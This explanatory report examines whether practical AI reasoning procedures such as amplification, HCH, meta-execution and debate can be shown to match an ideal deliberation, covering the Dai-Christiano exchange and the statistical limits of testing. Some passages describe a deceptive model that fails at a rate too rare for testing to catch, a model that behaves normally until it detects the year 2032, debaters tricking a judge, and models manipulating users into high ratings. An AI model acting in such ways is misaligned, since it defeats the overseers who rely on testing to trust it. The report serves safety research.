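# Can a practical reasoning procedure be shown to match its ideal on every question?

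## The ideal, the procedure and what it means for them to match

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. Part of the field deals with questions that people answer badly on their own, such as how to set economic policy or secure a large computer network, but would still like a machine to answer correctly. Several proposals define the right answer to such a question as the one that some ideal deliberation would reach, for instance careful people thinking for a very long time. Nobody can run that deliberation, so the proposals add a more practical method of reasoning that should give the same answers. In this report, the ideal deliberation is called the target, the practical method is called the procedure, and the distance between their answers to a given question is called the discrepancy.

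### Why an ideal at all

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* starts from the premise that human values, meaning people's full set of detailed preferences, are too complex for simple rules to describe. That makes them hard to write down and build into a machine directly. A programme that learns values from data also needs a satisfactory definition of them first. Ideal deliberation defines them without listing them, by counting as correct whatever the deliberators would conclude.

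The other motive is the lack of ground truth, an independent record of correct answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a city that must choose between two designs for a public transit system. An AI could imitate human judgments about transit, but those may be far from the best available. It could learn from how transit systems turn out, but each new data point takes ten years to arrive. It could maximise something easy to measure, such as reported user satisfaction, but it might then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. The choice also involves value judgments, such as which risks the city should accept. Because the transit question mixes fact and value, it is a good example to use when discussing the ideals and the procedures.

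### Candidates for the target

Wei Dai, a writer on alignment, proposed one candidate for the ideal in an exchange with Paul Christiano, the researcher behind several of the procedures, under the post *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*. In this definition, ideal reasoning is the distribution of outcomes that results when a group of humans deliberates on a question in an ideally safe and supportive environment. It is a distribution because the same people might reach a different outcome if they started again. On the transit question, the group could argue about ridership and fairness for decades, with no deadline and no lobbyists, and perhaps seven runs in ten would favour the first design.

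A simpler candidate is one person who thinks for as long as they like. This avoids group politics, but it also removes colleagues who might notice a mistake. Someone who spends a thousand years on transit policy may get stuck, or may change so much that their original self would not trust them.

Paul Christiano's post *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016) uses many copies of a person instead of one long life. Suppose that Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Faced with the two transit designs, Hugh might ask which is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong. The copy who receives the cost question might ask others about construction, maintenance and how to trade immediate costs against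 distant ones.

We can only guess how much such a tree could do. A commenter on the post, cousin_it, asked about a tree of ten levels in which each person has one day and ten queries. Christiano thought it could do roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. A full tree of that size holds about 1.1 billion copies, or some three million years of work in one-day pieces. The answers also depend on who Hugh is and how long each copy has. In his earlier essay *implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano concedes that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. He hopes that an adult with a few days is past some threshold, because an adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the reply.

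Reflective equilibrium is the oldest of these ideas, and John Rawls made the term familiar in moral philosophy. A person adjusts general principles and particular judgments to one another until they fit. A city councillor might believe that cost per passenger should decide between transit designs, but find it unacceptable that this principle would leave a poor district without a station. The councillor would then revise either the principle or the judgment that the outcome is unacceptable. *Implementing our considered judgment* formalizes the idea. Let J be any function that answers questions, and let R[J] be the function that returns the answer Christiano would give to each question after a few days in which he may consult J as often as he likes. If J = R[J], further reflection with J's help does not change the answers, and he calls that state a reflective equilibrium. HCH satisfies the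 same equation, with Hugh in Christiano's place.

### The procedures

Amplification followed by imitation starts with a human expert H and a machine-learning model X that at first answers at random. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the team of H and several copies of X. Training runs four processes in parallel:

1. The team takes a question from a distribution D. H poses a subquestion, X answers it, H poses another, and after a fixed number of rounds H writes an answer to the original question.
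2. A second model, H′, learns to predict H's decisions, meaning the subquestions and the final answers. This spares human time.
3. H′ takes H's seat, and the new team answers many more questions.
4. X learns to predict the new team's answers directly, in one step.

In the transit case, H at first gets nothing useful from X, so H relies on unaided judgment. Once X can estimate what a comparable project cost, H can use such estimates to compare construction budgets, and X learns to make that comparison in one step. H can then ask X about total cost. If all goes well, X eventually names the better design immediately, and its answers approximate those of an exponentially large team of copies of H.

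*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the method as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), a human who answers with access to M. Perfect imitation would mean M = Amp(M), which is the same equation as for HCH.

Real imitation falls short of that. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, with a hand-written program in place of the human. X learned the tasks almost as fast as a model that trained on the correct answers. But X was always less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team was slightly less accurate on questions one level deeper than X was on the level the team built on, so each round introduces some discrepancy. Training also copies only the team's answers and discards the division into subquestions. X may therefore reach its verdict on the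 transit designs in a quite different way, and an argument that Hugh's tree reasons well does not automatically apply to X. Christiano notes a related gap in his definitions, where a predictor's forecast of what a human would say after consulting that same predictor is totally different from the predictor's forecast of HCH. The former is easier to build and generally worse.

Meta-execution, also Christiano's proposal, restricts what each copy of the reasoner can see. The question becomes a tree of messages, each with a little text and some pointers to other messages. A copy can open a pointer, start a new copy, send a message to a copy and read the reply, or finish by answering whoever asked. The first copy to receive the transit question might see only "Which of [red] and [blue] would serve the city better?", where the bracketed words point to two proposals of a hundred pages each. It can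 ask a second copy for the lifetime cost of [red] without opening either proposal. The second asks a third for the construction budget in one chapter, and a fourth compares two numbers. Each copy replies to the one that asked it, and no copy reads a whole proposal.

Each look and each message uses one unit of a fixed budget, and a copy that asks a question must pass part of its own budget along with the question, so the process has to stop. A faster model can then learn to imitate the result, as in ordinary amplification. The narrow view serves what Christiano calls security amplification, which aims to make it harder to find inputs that lead the reasoner astray.

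Debate replaces the cooperating team with opponents. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. After training, the system can state its answer without debating.

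Suppose Alice names the first transit design and Bob the second. Alice says hers is cheaper over thirty years. Bob objects that her figure leaves out tunnel maintenance. Alice points to the line in the budget that includes it, and the judge reads that line. The judge never hears about waiting times or the effect on the landscape, but the short exchange is still evidence about them, because Bob would have raised a stronger objection if he had one. Similarly, one game of Go between strong players is evidence about positions that never came up.

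Debate aims to match the answer given by the full tree of arguments. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call this ideal M, a computation that produces every argument and counterargument at every stage and asks a (simulated) human to judge each path. Running M would take far too much computation, and debate should return its answer from a single path. Whether it does depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat that claim as empirical in any particular setting, while the theorems about debate replace it with explicit mathematical conditions. The transit question is also difficult for debate because its answer weighs many considerations against each other, while a debate follows only one. A debater can state a summary of all the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of it. Irving and colleagues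 say that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but that it is unclear whether it gives the right outcome in general.

### Two ways to match

Let T(q) be the target's answer to a question q and P(q) the procedure's answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the simplest setting, in which every question has a yes-or-no answer, a function L gives the correct one, and human judgment is an oracle that the debaters and the judge can query. In that setting, T is L, and the discrepancy d(q) is 0 if P(q) and T(q) agree and 1 if they do not.

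For a target such as Dai's group, T and P are probability distributions over answers, and a natural measure is the total variation distance:

d(q) = ½ Σₐ |T(a | q) − P(a | q)|

The sum runs over all possible answers a. If the group would favour the first transit design in 70% of runs and the procedure favours it in 60%, then d(q) = ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

Now fix a tolerance δ, the largest discrepancy that anyone is willing to accept. A worst-case guarantee has the form

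d(q) ≤ δ for every question q.

An average-case guarantee needs two further ingredients, a distribution μ from which questions come and a failure rate ε:

Pr[d(q) > δ] ≤ ε when q comes from μ.

Suppose a city's planning office could ask a million different questions, and the procedure agrees with the target on all but ten, where it gives the opposite answer. If μ picks questions uniformly, the average-case guarantee holds with δ = 0 and ε = 0.00001. The worst-case guarantee fails by the largest possible margin, since d(q) = 1 on ten questions. If those ten decide large contracts and make up one in a hundred of the questions the office actually asks, the failure rate in use is 1%, a thousand times ε. A contractor who knows the ten and can choose what the office asks can get a wrong answer every time.

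*implementing our considered judgment* gives a starker version of the same example. A machine that is right on 99.999% of random questions may be useless, because nearly all random strings are meaningless and it could be wrong on every question that makes sense. Christiano proposes having the predictor generate its own training questions, so that they follow the same distribution as the ones people and copies actually ask. This gives a better μ, but the guarantee is still only an average.

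The worst-case bound holds exactly when the average-case bound holds for every μ with some ε below 1. A worst-case bound implies the average-case bound for every μ, with ε = 0. Conversely, suppose the average-case bound holds for every μ, with some ε below 1. If μ puts all its probability on a single question, the chance of failure is either 0 or 1, and since ε is below 1 it must be 0. The bound therefore holds on that question, and by the same reasoning on every other. The two guarantees therefore differ only in who or what chooses μ.

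Buhl and colleagues limit their claim to the average error rate. Their argument would show that a research agent inside an AI company errs in at most a fraction ε of cases, though they do not think anyone could make this argument strongly yet. They pair this bound with a low-stakes setting, in which the harm any one decision can do, multiplied by the delay before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. A bound on the average is not enough in a high-stakes setting, where a few errors can do great harm. They also exclude questions that involve value judgments, which would rule out the transit choice as it stands.

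Their argument also distinguishes the claim that the system's outputs agree with slightly perturbed outputs of M from the claim that such outputs of M are mostly true. The discrepancy measures only the agreement, so a procedure that perfectly copies a target whose outputs are mostly false has a discrepancy of zero.

### When the target is not unique

All of this assumes that T(q) is well defined, which may not be true for HCH. HCH is defined as a fixed point, a function J with J = R[J], and such an equation can have many solutions.

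Suppose that Hugh believes the first transit design will attract riders if and only if its trains run often, and that its trains will run often if and only if fares from riders pay for them. Asked about either riders or trains, he consults HCH about the other and repeats its answer. Answering "yes" to both questions satisfies the equation, but so does answering "no" to both, or "yes" to both with any probability in between. The definition therefore doesn't determine HCH's answers.

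A solution always exists if J may answer at random. *implementing our considered judgment* represents questions and answers as computer files of limited size, so there are finitely many of each, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one randomised J with J = R[J]. Randomness is necessary because, if Hugh always contradicted the machine's answer to some yes-or-no question, neither answer would be stable, and the only solution would be to answer "yes" with probability one half. The theorem does not limit the number of solutions.

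Some solutions could be strange. The same essay imagines a "virus" V, an answer that leads anyone who reads it to reply with V to any question they are working on. If every answer is V, the equation holds. Christiano thought such an extreme case unlikely, because he can answer some questions directly and would hardly answer those with V. He found unanticipated answers with surprising effects more plausible once the reasoning involves brute-force searches or circular dependencies. When cousin_it raised the same worry in a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano agreed that a whole class of solutions exists when the queries are not well-founded, and said that ruling out a bad one takes work.

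The problem is hard to detect from inside the procedure. If Hugh audited the model by reworking a sample of questions with its help and comparing his results with its own answers, the two would agree at any fixed point, good or bad.

Queries are well-founded when every chain of consultation ends. Chess nearly has this property, because whether White wins from a position depends on the positions one move later, and so on down to checkmate. But positions can repeat, and unless Hugh treats repetition as a draw, the loop can take any value. Another commenter, Vaniver, suggested that Hugh answer the questions he can, split the questions he can't, and pass down a record of those already open, so that a copy can notice a loop and report that it made no progress.

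A depth limit is cruder, but it always leaves one target for a given Hugh. Let HCH₀ be Hugh alone, and let HCHₙ₊₁ be Hugh with access to HCHₙ. Each level is then determined by the one below it. But the answers may not settle as n grows. If Hugh always contradicts the machine, his answer switches between "yes" and "no" with each added level. On riders and trains, the copies only repeat what they hear, so if Hugh's unaided guess is "yes" to both, the top-level answer to both is "yes" at any depth.

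## The argument that matching outcomes is not enough

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, published *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* on 16 July 2017. She wrote mainly about ALBA, Christiano's design for building an aligned AI out of learning, with amplification to make it more capable. She thought the design rested on plausibility arguments, such as that amplification plausibly works and that a red team (people or systems that look for inputs on which an AI behaves badly) can plausibly find the failures. Such arguments are hard to act on because someone can find a claim plausible without having a model strong enough to prove it. She added that nobody had a model of limited reasoners under which a scheme like HCH would work.

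Christiano replied in the comments that he didn't expect a formal proof either. He wanted an argument from plausible empirical assumptions backed by very good evidence. He also agreed that nobody could be confident in any alignment scheme without a better understanding of deliberation, though he would rather find out exactly which facts are needed than develop a general account of good reasoning. Dai then asked what a better understanding of deliberation could consist of.

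### White-box and black-box understanding

Dai could see two possibilities. One is white-box understanding, which means knowing what good reasoning is. Someone with this understanding can define ideal reasoning formally, explain why the definition is right, and explain why a specific algorithm approximates it well. People understand addition in this way. An engineer who can prove that a circuit adds correctly doesn't need to test it on all of the roughly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers.

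Black-box understanding takes the conclusions of Dai's ideal group as the standard, without examining what makes reasoning good. The aim is to show, using only evidence about answers, that a practical procedure such as meta-execution produces an acceptably similar distribution of outcomes.

Dai noted that he was using the two terms in a slightly unusual sense, to describe ways of understanding deliberation rather than kinds of program. In this sense, a researcher who can inspect every number inside a neural network has a white-box understanding only if they can also explain why the network's computation is a good way to reason.

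He suspected that Christiano was relying on black-box understanding without saying so. His case against it, including a premise about opaque parts that he supplied later in the thread, runs as follows:

1. To trust an alignment scheme, people need grounds for believing that it reasons well, and those grounds are either white-box or black-box.
2. White-box grounds seem unavailable if the procedure contains an opaque part, such as a machine-learned imitation of a human.
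3. People would therefore have to show that the procedure's outcomes are distributed almost as the target's are.
4. Before any evidence comes in, it is unlikely that a given procedure meets this standard.
5. For some questions, including philosophical ones, nobody can find out what the target would answer, so there is nothing to compare.
6. Where people can collect the target's answers, even plentiful agreement leaves room for edge cases.
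7. It is therefore hard to see what evidence, gathered in the time available, could justify confidence.

The conclusion is a challenge rather than a proof. Dai said he could not see what would change his mind, which is weaker than saying nothing could.

Steps 4 and 6 depend on each other. A test on a thousand random questions can barely distinguish a procedure that matches the target everywhere from one that fails on one question in a million, because both will almost certainly answer every test question correctly. Someone who thought the rare flaw was a hundred times more likely than a perfect match before the test should still think so afterwards. The test does rule out procedures that fail often, but beliefs about rare failures still come almost entirely from the prior.

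Dai's low prior does not extend to highly accurate uploads, meaning software copies of human brains, which could approximate the ideal group very directly because they would go through nearly the same process. Meta-execution would not, because, as Dai pointed out, it is built from a component that imitates short stretches of human behaviour and throws away internal changes that might matter in the long run. Another comment in the thread explains that an argument or explanation changes a listener's mind in ways the listener may be unable to put into words. For example, a member of the ideal group who spent a month riding buses might come back with a feel for which of the planners' promises to believe. A copy that works for ten minutes and passes on a written message can't convey that feel.

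Dai also considered whether the target might be more predictable if the ideal group started by adopting rules for its later deliberation, which a procedure could then follow too. He doubted this would help, because the group would probably spend a long time comparing ways to deliberate before it chose one, and its rules would probably include ways to abandon them. Anyone building the procedure would have to predict which rules the group would eventually settle on. These might vary, since different groups, or the same group on different questions, could settle on different rules.

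### Whether an AI has to match the target

Christiano rejected the standard in his reply, though he did not deny that edge cases are hard to exclude. He wrote that an aligned AI needs to be competent and to help people remain in control of it while they reflect in whatever way they prefer. It does not need to share the preferences they would have after reflection. He hoped to show that deliberation can become smarter without introducing "bad" optimisation, which he tentatively took to mean incorrigible optimisation. A corrigible system is disposed to cooperate with the people in charge and to help them notice and correct mistakes.

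On the transit question, such an AI could forecast passenger numbers, tell the council how uncertain the forecasts are, and leave the council free to change its mind. It would not have to name the design that the ideal group would choose. A wrong forecast might lead the city to waste money on a tunnel, but the city could still learn from the mistake.

This changes what someone has to prove. The procedure can differ greatly from its ideal on some questions, provided that people can recover from the resulting mistakes. But the claim about control has to hold on every input, since an opponent may be able to bring about the one situation in which it fails. Christiano's reply therefore still requires a worst-case guarantee, though about a narrower property. Control is also little help with a mistake that nobody notices until it is irreversible.

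Christiano thought the narrower property was easier to establish. In the thread he said that arguing that a process doesn't optimise for something bad looked easier than arguing that it is normatively correct, meaning that it reasons as one ought to. He agreed that both are hard to formalise or achieve, but thought that avoiding bad optimisation might even be part of normative correctness, since his best guess was that good reasoners need a "cognitive immune system". Dai asked what a formal version of competence and control would look like, and how anyone would conclude that an AI had both, but Christiano did not offer a formal version.

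He did say that a claim of competence can be empirical. For many abilities that is plainly right. A city can compare a ridership forecast with actual ridership, and a company can hire attackers to test a network's defences. Dai objected that an AI which can't work out what someone would value on reflection is incompetent in at least one respect, and probably in others too. One could define competence to exclude such abilities, but would then have to argue that the remaining abilities are enough.

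Dai's objection is weak against the simplest ways of leaving people in control and much stronger against an AI whose main job is to advise. Obeying an order to shut down takes little knowledge of anyone's deeper values. Giving advice without manipulating people takes more, because the adviser has to distinguish influence people would endorse on reflection from influence they would resent.

*ALBA*, a post about Christiano's design, objects to the division on different grounds, arguing that "aligned" has no definite meaning apart from an agent's capacity. Its example is a reward function that fits human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people have thought of. A weak agent may never leave those circumstances, but a stronger one can create new circumstances where nobody has checked whether the reward still fits. If this argument is right, evidence that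 a system leaves people in control at one level of ability does not automatically carry over to the next.

### Toasters, SAT solvers and textbooks

Christiano also replied that Dai's standard would forbid things that everyone sensibly accepts. Suppose, he wrote, that he reasons correctly but also uses a toaster designed by an engineer who is less capable than he is in every respect. He watched the engineer work to make sure there were no tricks, and he checked that the toaster makes toast, but he has no philosophical or mathematical understanding of how the engineer arrived at the design. Dai's standard seems to let him use the toaster only if it leaves the distribution of his conclusions unchanged. It probably does change the distribution, because what he eats slightly affects which of his drives has the most influence.

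He asked the same question about a relativity textbook and a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. What property makes an opaque object a problem, and how would one measure it?

Dai explained that he calls an object "opaque" if it is complex and was not designed to be easy to reason about. An ordinary microprocessor is opaque because it may contain flaws or backdoors that are hard to detect, while one designed to be provably correct is transparent. An AI that reasoned correctly could show that a toaster has no influence on its reasoning. It could check each answer from the SAT solver, and it might be able to verify that the textbook contains nothing that would manipulate or bias it.

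None of this satisfied Christiano, who pointed out that new memories change the output of deliberation by default, so it is not so easy to show that there was no influence. Checking a textbook for manipulation was also close to what he had already been proposing, since it means looking for bad influence rather than comparing distributions of outcomes.

He said of the SAT solver that solutions from an arbitrarily powerful adversary don't seem safe for anything. Checking a solution confirms that it satisfies the formula, but if a million solutions satisfy it, the adversary decides which one the user gets. If a city asked for a timetable meeting five hundred written constraints, it would get one that meets them all but might be the worst possible in every respect the city forgot to write down. Someone in the thread suggested breaking encryption as a safe use. That is a better case, because when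 only one key fits, the adversary can't choose which solution to give.

Dai's next argument was that Christiano has no white-box understanding of his own reasoning, so he can only trust the toaster on black-box grounds, but that those grounds are strong in this case. Human deliberation already varies from one run to the next. A different breakfast might lead the transit group to favour the second design in one run, while the share of runs that favour the first stays very close to 70%. Christiano could also have worked out the textbook's contents himself with enough time, and people have plenty of experience of reading each other's textbooks without going permanently astray.

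Dai argued that even if people could gather as much evidence about meta-execution as a reader has about a textbook, it would not be enough, because an AI that has to deal with superintelligent rivals needs much stronger assurance than a reader does. A textbook might contain subtle mistakes that lead to wrong conclusions on certain questions, and those mistakes are harmless only as long as nobody can exploit them. For example, a formula might give the wrong orbit for one rare arrangement of satellites. An engineer could use the book for a whole career without running into the error, but a competitor who knows about it could offer the engineer a contract for exactly that arrangement.

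This explains why trust in a toaster doesn't transfer to meta-execution, but the same reasoning applies to the people the AI is supposed to help. Christiano had said he was happy to trust his future self, even one who uses toasters and textbooks. An opponent clever enough to find the one bad formula in a book could presumably find an argument that would mislead that future self. Dai's ideal group avoids this problem only because its environment is defined as safe. A fairer test would be whether the procedure adds weaknesses to those its users already have. Christiano did not answer the point about exploitation, and the exchange ended there.

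### Questions that would take billions of years

Dai's argument relies heavily on philosophy and on hostile opponents. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger raised a similar problem that requires neither. He explained it in a comment under Stuart Armstrong's post *Assuming we've solved X, could we do Y*. The post came out of a session Krueger had led at an AI safety unconference.

Krueger was concerned with schemes, such as debate and amplification, in which helper AIs inform human judgments. He describes them as starting from some trusted way of making decisions, such as one human with unlimited time, and trying to make it faster without changing the decisions. An agent trained this way might take seconds to decide something that would take the trusted process billions of years.

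He saw no way to check whether the agent is faithful on such questions. The obvious method is to train it on questions that the trusted process can answer quickly, treat those answers as ground truth, and hope that the agent generalises to questions that take the process longer.

More test questions of the same sort do not help. If the test distribution μ contains only quick questions, an agent can have a failure rate of zero under μ and still be wrong on every slow question. If an agent trained on questions that take a person a minute succeeded on questions that take a year, that would be real evidence that it generalises. But a year is less than a million times as long as a minute, and to answer questions that take a billion years, the agent would have to generalise by a further factor of a billion.

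Krueger had hoped that the session would produce less naive experiments. One commenter replied that researchers first need to understand the trusted process, or at least make assumptions about it. If they treat it as a black box, there may be a class of questions on which no such scheme can approximate it. A perfect test result would then show only that the test had included none of those questions. The commenter's example was a hash function hidden inside a human brain.

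Krueger at first doubted that such questions could exist. In these schemes the human is like a chief executive with AI advisers, and can ignore their advice and decide alone, so the scheme should do at least as well as an unaided human with the same amount of time. That comparison helps little when the target has billions of years and the human has an afternoon. Krueger himself later recognized that to do the work of a long deliberation in a short time, a scheme has to split it into parts that can run in parallel, which may not work well for every problem.

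The comparison also assumes that the human knows when to ignore the advisers. Krueger imagined two copies of himself, one deciding with AI helpers and the other without, who reach different decisions. He would be more inclined to trust the copy without helpers, because the helpers might have had a bad influence on the other. But if he always trusted the unaided copy, the helpers could never improve a decision. He can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the helpers corrected a mistake or caused one.

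### Whether anyone can define the target first

During the session, Krueger asked the group to assume that someone had already solved the problem of defining human values, so that they could discuss whether debate would implement the definition safely. Armstrong objects to this assumption in his post. He compares it to asking in 1933, just after Leó Szilárd had thought of the nuclear chain reaction, whether one could build a bomb "assuming we've solved" chain reactions. If "solved" means having detailed, workable plans for a bomb, the answer is trivially yes. If it means only that some collection of matter can sustain a chain reaction, the assumption is almost useless because all the work remains.

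The group had been discussing a definition of human values as roughly what people would answer if they could think about a question for thousands of years. Somebody could trick or coerce them during that time, so the circumstances matter. If the definition leaves out what counts as trickery, the designers of a debate system still have to work that out, because a debater might trick the judge. If the definition includes it, much of the implementation problem is already solved. In the extreme case, the definition is a finished computer program that settles every such detail, and the only remaining question is whether the AI can run code.

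The objection also applies to Dai's ideal group. In an "ideally safe" environment, nobody misleads the group, but the phrase doesn't specify how to tell a misleading argument from a persuasive one. Two researchers who draw that line differently have different targets, so they could disagree about whether the same answer from the same procedure is a match or an edge case.

Krueger thought it reasonable to assume, for discussion, that manipulation can be specified tolerably well in principle. He wanted to keep the process that defines "what we want" separate from the means of approximating it. Armstrong agreed that the separation is useful but said nobody can make it complete yet.

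*Assuming we've solved X, could we do Y* also proposes more careful assumptions. One could assume an algorithm A that needs ten years of running time to work out the decision people would reach if they debated for a thousand years. That leaves two well-defined problems: whether a faster procedure can approximate A, and whether the thousand-year decision is a good definition of human values. Or one could assume only a few properties that any acceptable definition would have. For example, most human values oppose the extinction of all intelligent beings, so one can ask whether debate would lead to extinction even if the rest of the definition is unknown. This second approach resembles Christiano's position, because it checks for particular features of a good outcome and doesn't require a match on everything.

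### The premises each side needs

Dai's argument assumes that agreement on tested questions is little evidence about the untested ones. If the questions or the reasoner had a structure that linked the answers, a procedure could not be right on the ordinary cases and wrong on the rest, and step 6 would fail. Dai also assumes that edge cases matter in practice, either because somebody will look for them or because a single accidental failure would do too much harm. Otherwise an average-case guarantee would be enough. To answer Christiano, he must also assume that no property weaker than matching the target would make an AI safe, or that any such property would be just as hard to establish. This is the least developed part of his case, and he supports it mainly by remarking that not knowing someone's values is a form of incompetence.

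Krueger's version does not need an adversary, but it depends on the possibility that slow questions differ from quick ones in ways that affect the answers. Armstrong's objection holds only while terms such as "trickery" lack a precise definition.

Christiano needs people to be able to test the kinds of competence that matter, and to stay in control with the help of an AI that doesn't know what they would value on reflection. He also needs most of their mistakes to be reversible. Finally, he needs some way to show that a system with opaque parts remains corrigible on inputs nobody has tried, where behavioural tests face the same difficulty that Dai raised about matching the target. A researcher at ARC, the research centre Christiano founded, describes a hoped-for alternative that would use structure found in a model during training to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without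 waiting for one to happen. The estimate would still depend on a description of the inputs the model will receive.

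## What a sample of test questions can establish

Dai and Krueger doubted that anyone could obtain the target's answers to the questions that matter most. Even with those answers, a tester would learn less than one might hope. Suppose a city's planning office could look up the target's answer to any question. The office draws n questions at random from a distribution μ, gives each one to the procedure, and finds that every answer matches the target's.

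### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that the procedure fails on a question from μ, where failing means having a discrepancy above the tolerance δ. The procedure passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

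(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 95% limit of 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After a thousand tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, and after a million it is 3 in a million. Raising the confidence level to 99% only raises the limit to 4.6/n, but halving the limit at either level takes twice as many tests.

The 95% is a property of the test, meaning that a procedure that fails more often than the limit would pass at most one time in twenty. The probability that the office has such a procedure, and that it passed by luck, depends on what the office had reason to believe beforehand, and Dai's prior was low.

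The formula also assumes that one comparison is enough to tell whether the procedure passes on a question. One comparison isn't enough when the target is a distribution of outcomes, as it is for Dai's ideal group. Suppose the group favours the first transit design in 70% of runs and the procedure favours it in 60%. For this question alone, the office would need about 350 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

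### A year's work for ten testers

Christiano has estimated how many tests people could run to look for attacks, meaning messages that make a careful human overseer stop cooperating. One person who tries a new query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, gets through about 200,000 in a year, so ten people get through 2 million. Christiano suspects that a little selection, such as trying the queries that look most dangerous, would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling. He concludes that it would be easy to check whether 100 million random queries contain an attack.

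The same budget can be used to compare a procedure with its target. If 100 million random questions produce no failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100 million, which still allows about 30 failures in a billion uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that deployed language models receive billions of queries a day.

Only 2 million of those tests would take place. The remaining factor of 50 is a judgment about how well testers can guess where the failures are. Without it, the limit is 1.5 in a million, or 1,500 failures in a billion uses. Dai doubted such guesses because any red team finds only the kinds of weakness that suit its abilities, and an adversary with different abilities may find others.

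Daniel Ziegler's experience at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gives some support to Dai. Ziegler's team trained a classifier to block story sentences that introduced a new injury, and paid people to write examples that would slip past it. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a 2022 interview with Filan, he called the results a little disappointing. Training on those examples helped against similar attacks but did not improve reliability on ordinary stories. The failures people think of are apparently not always the ones that occur by chance.

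Ziegler also described how a deceptive model could misbehave at random, at a rate low enough to escape notice in training but high enough to matter after release. For example, a model that fails at a rate of one in 200 million has a 61% chance of passing 100 million random tests without a failure, and a 99% chance of failing at least once in the next billion uses.

### Questions that somebody has chosen

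So far the questions in use have come from the same distribution as the test questions. Let η be the distribution of questions people actually ask, and suppose that no question is more than 2ᵏ times as likely under η as under μ. Christiano calls k the number of bits of selection pressure. (He introduced the measure as part of a plan for making attacks harder to find.) Write ε for the failure rate under μ. Adding up the probability of every question on which the procedure fails gives

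failure rate under η = Σ η(q) ≤ 2ᵏ Σ μ(q) = 2ᵏ·ε

With ε at 3 in 100 million, the limit after a clean test on 100 million questions, the bound grows as follows.

| Bits of selection, k | Largest increase in any question's probability | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures permitted in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3 in 100 million | 30 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 3 in 100,000 | about 31,000 |
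| 20 | about 1 million times | 3% | about 31 million |
| 25 | about 34 million times | none (the formula gives 101%) | all of them |

At 25 bits, the year of testing no longer guarantees anything. In general, a test of n questions that finds no errors gives a guarantee only up to log₂(n/3) bits, so doubling the number of questions adds one bit.

Ten bits is a small amount of selection pressure. A contractor would apply about that much by drawing a thousand random questions, seeing how the procedure answers each, and submitting only the most profitable one. The ten bad questions in the planning-office example also raised the failure rate by a factor of about a thousand. A debater who chooses which subquestion to put before the judge also applies selection pressure.

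The number of bits measures how rare the chosen questions were under μ, which may have little to do with how much effort it took to choose them. Random sampling would almost never produce a particular page of original text, so a single page can represent hundreds of bits. Most of this selection is harmless. A long question about sewers is extremely rare, but someone who asks it because of a blocked sewer isn't especially likely to hit the procedure's weak points. The bound describes the worst case for k bits of selection, and an opponent who can recognise failures may come close to it.

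A sample of test questions can miss a failure that later becomes common, even if no opponent is trying to trigger it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hardly any test inputs written in 2025 would contain convincing signs of that date, but nearly all inputs in 2032 would.

Christiano said he felt pretty safe assuming that 10⁸ random queries (about 27 bits) would contain no attack on a careful overseer, and pretty unsafe with numbers like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He wasn't sure where in between the attacks would begin. Testing could confirm his intuition at the lower end, but ten people who together tried two million queries a year would need about 5 × 10²³ years to try 10³⁰. Confidence about the roughly 70 bits in between has to come from something other than sampling.

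### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants ran into this difficulty long before anyone raised it about AI. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. The average time to failure of such a system is about 10¹⁰ hours. One copy on a test bench would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing, and with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

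One way they tried to get round the arithmetic was to watch a program improve as programmers removed its bugs, and to extrapolate. In one set of data, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The system in their example takes ten inputs a second, so it needs a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the line continued, the program would reach that after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would be so rare that testers would wait about 340,000 years to see it.

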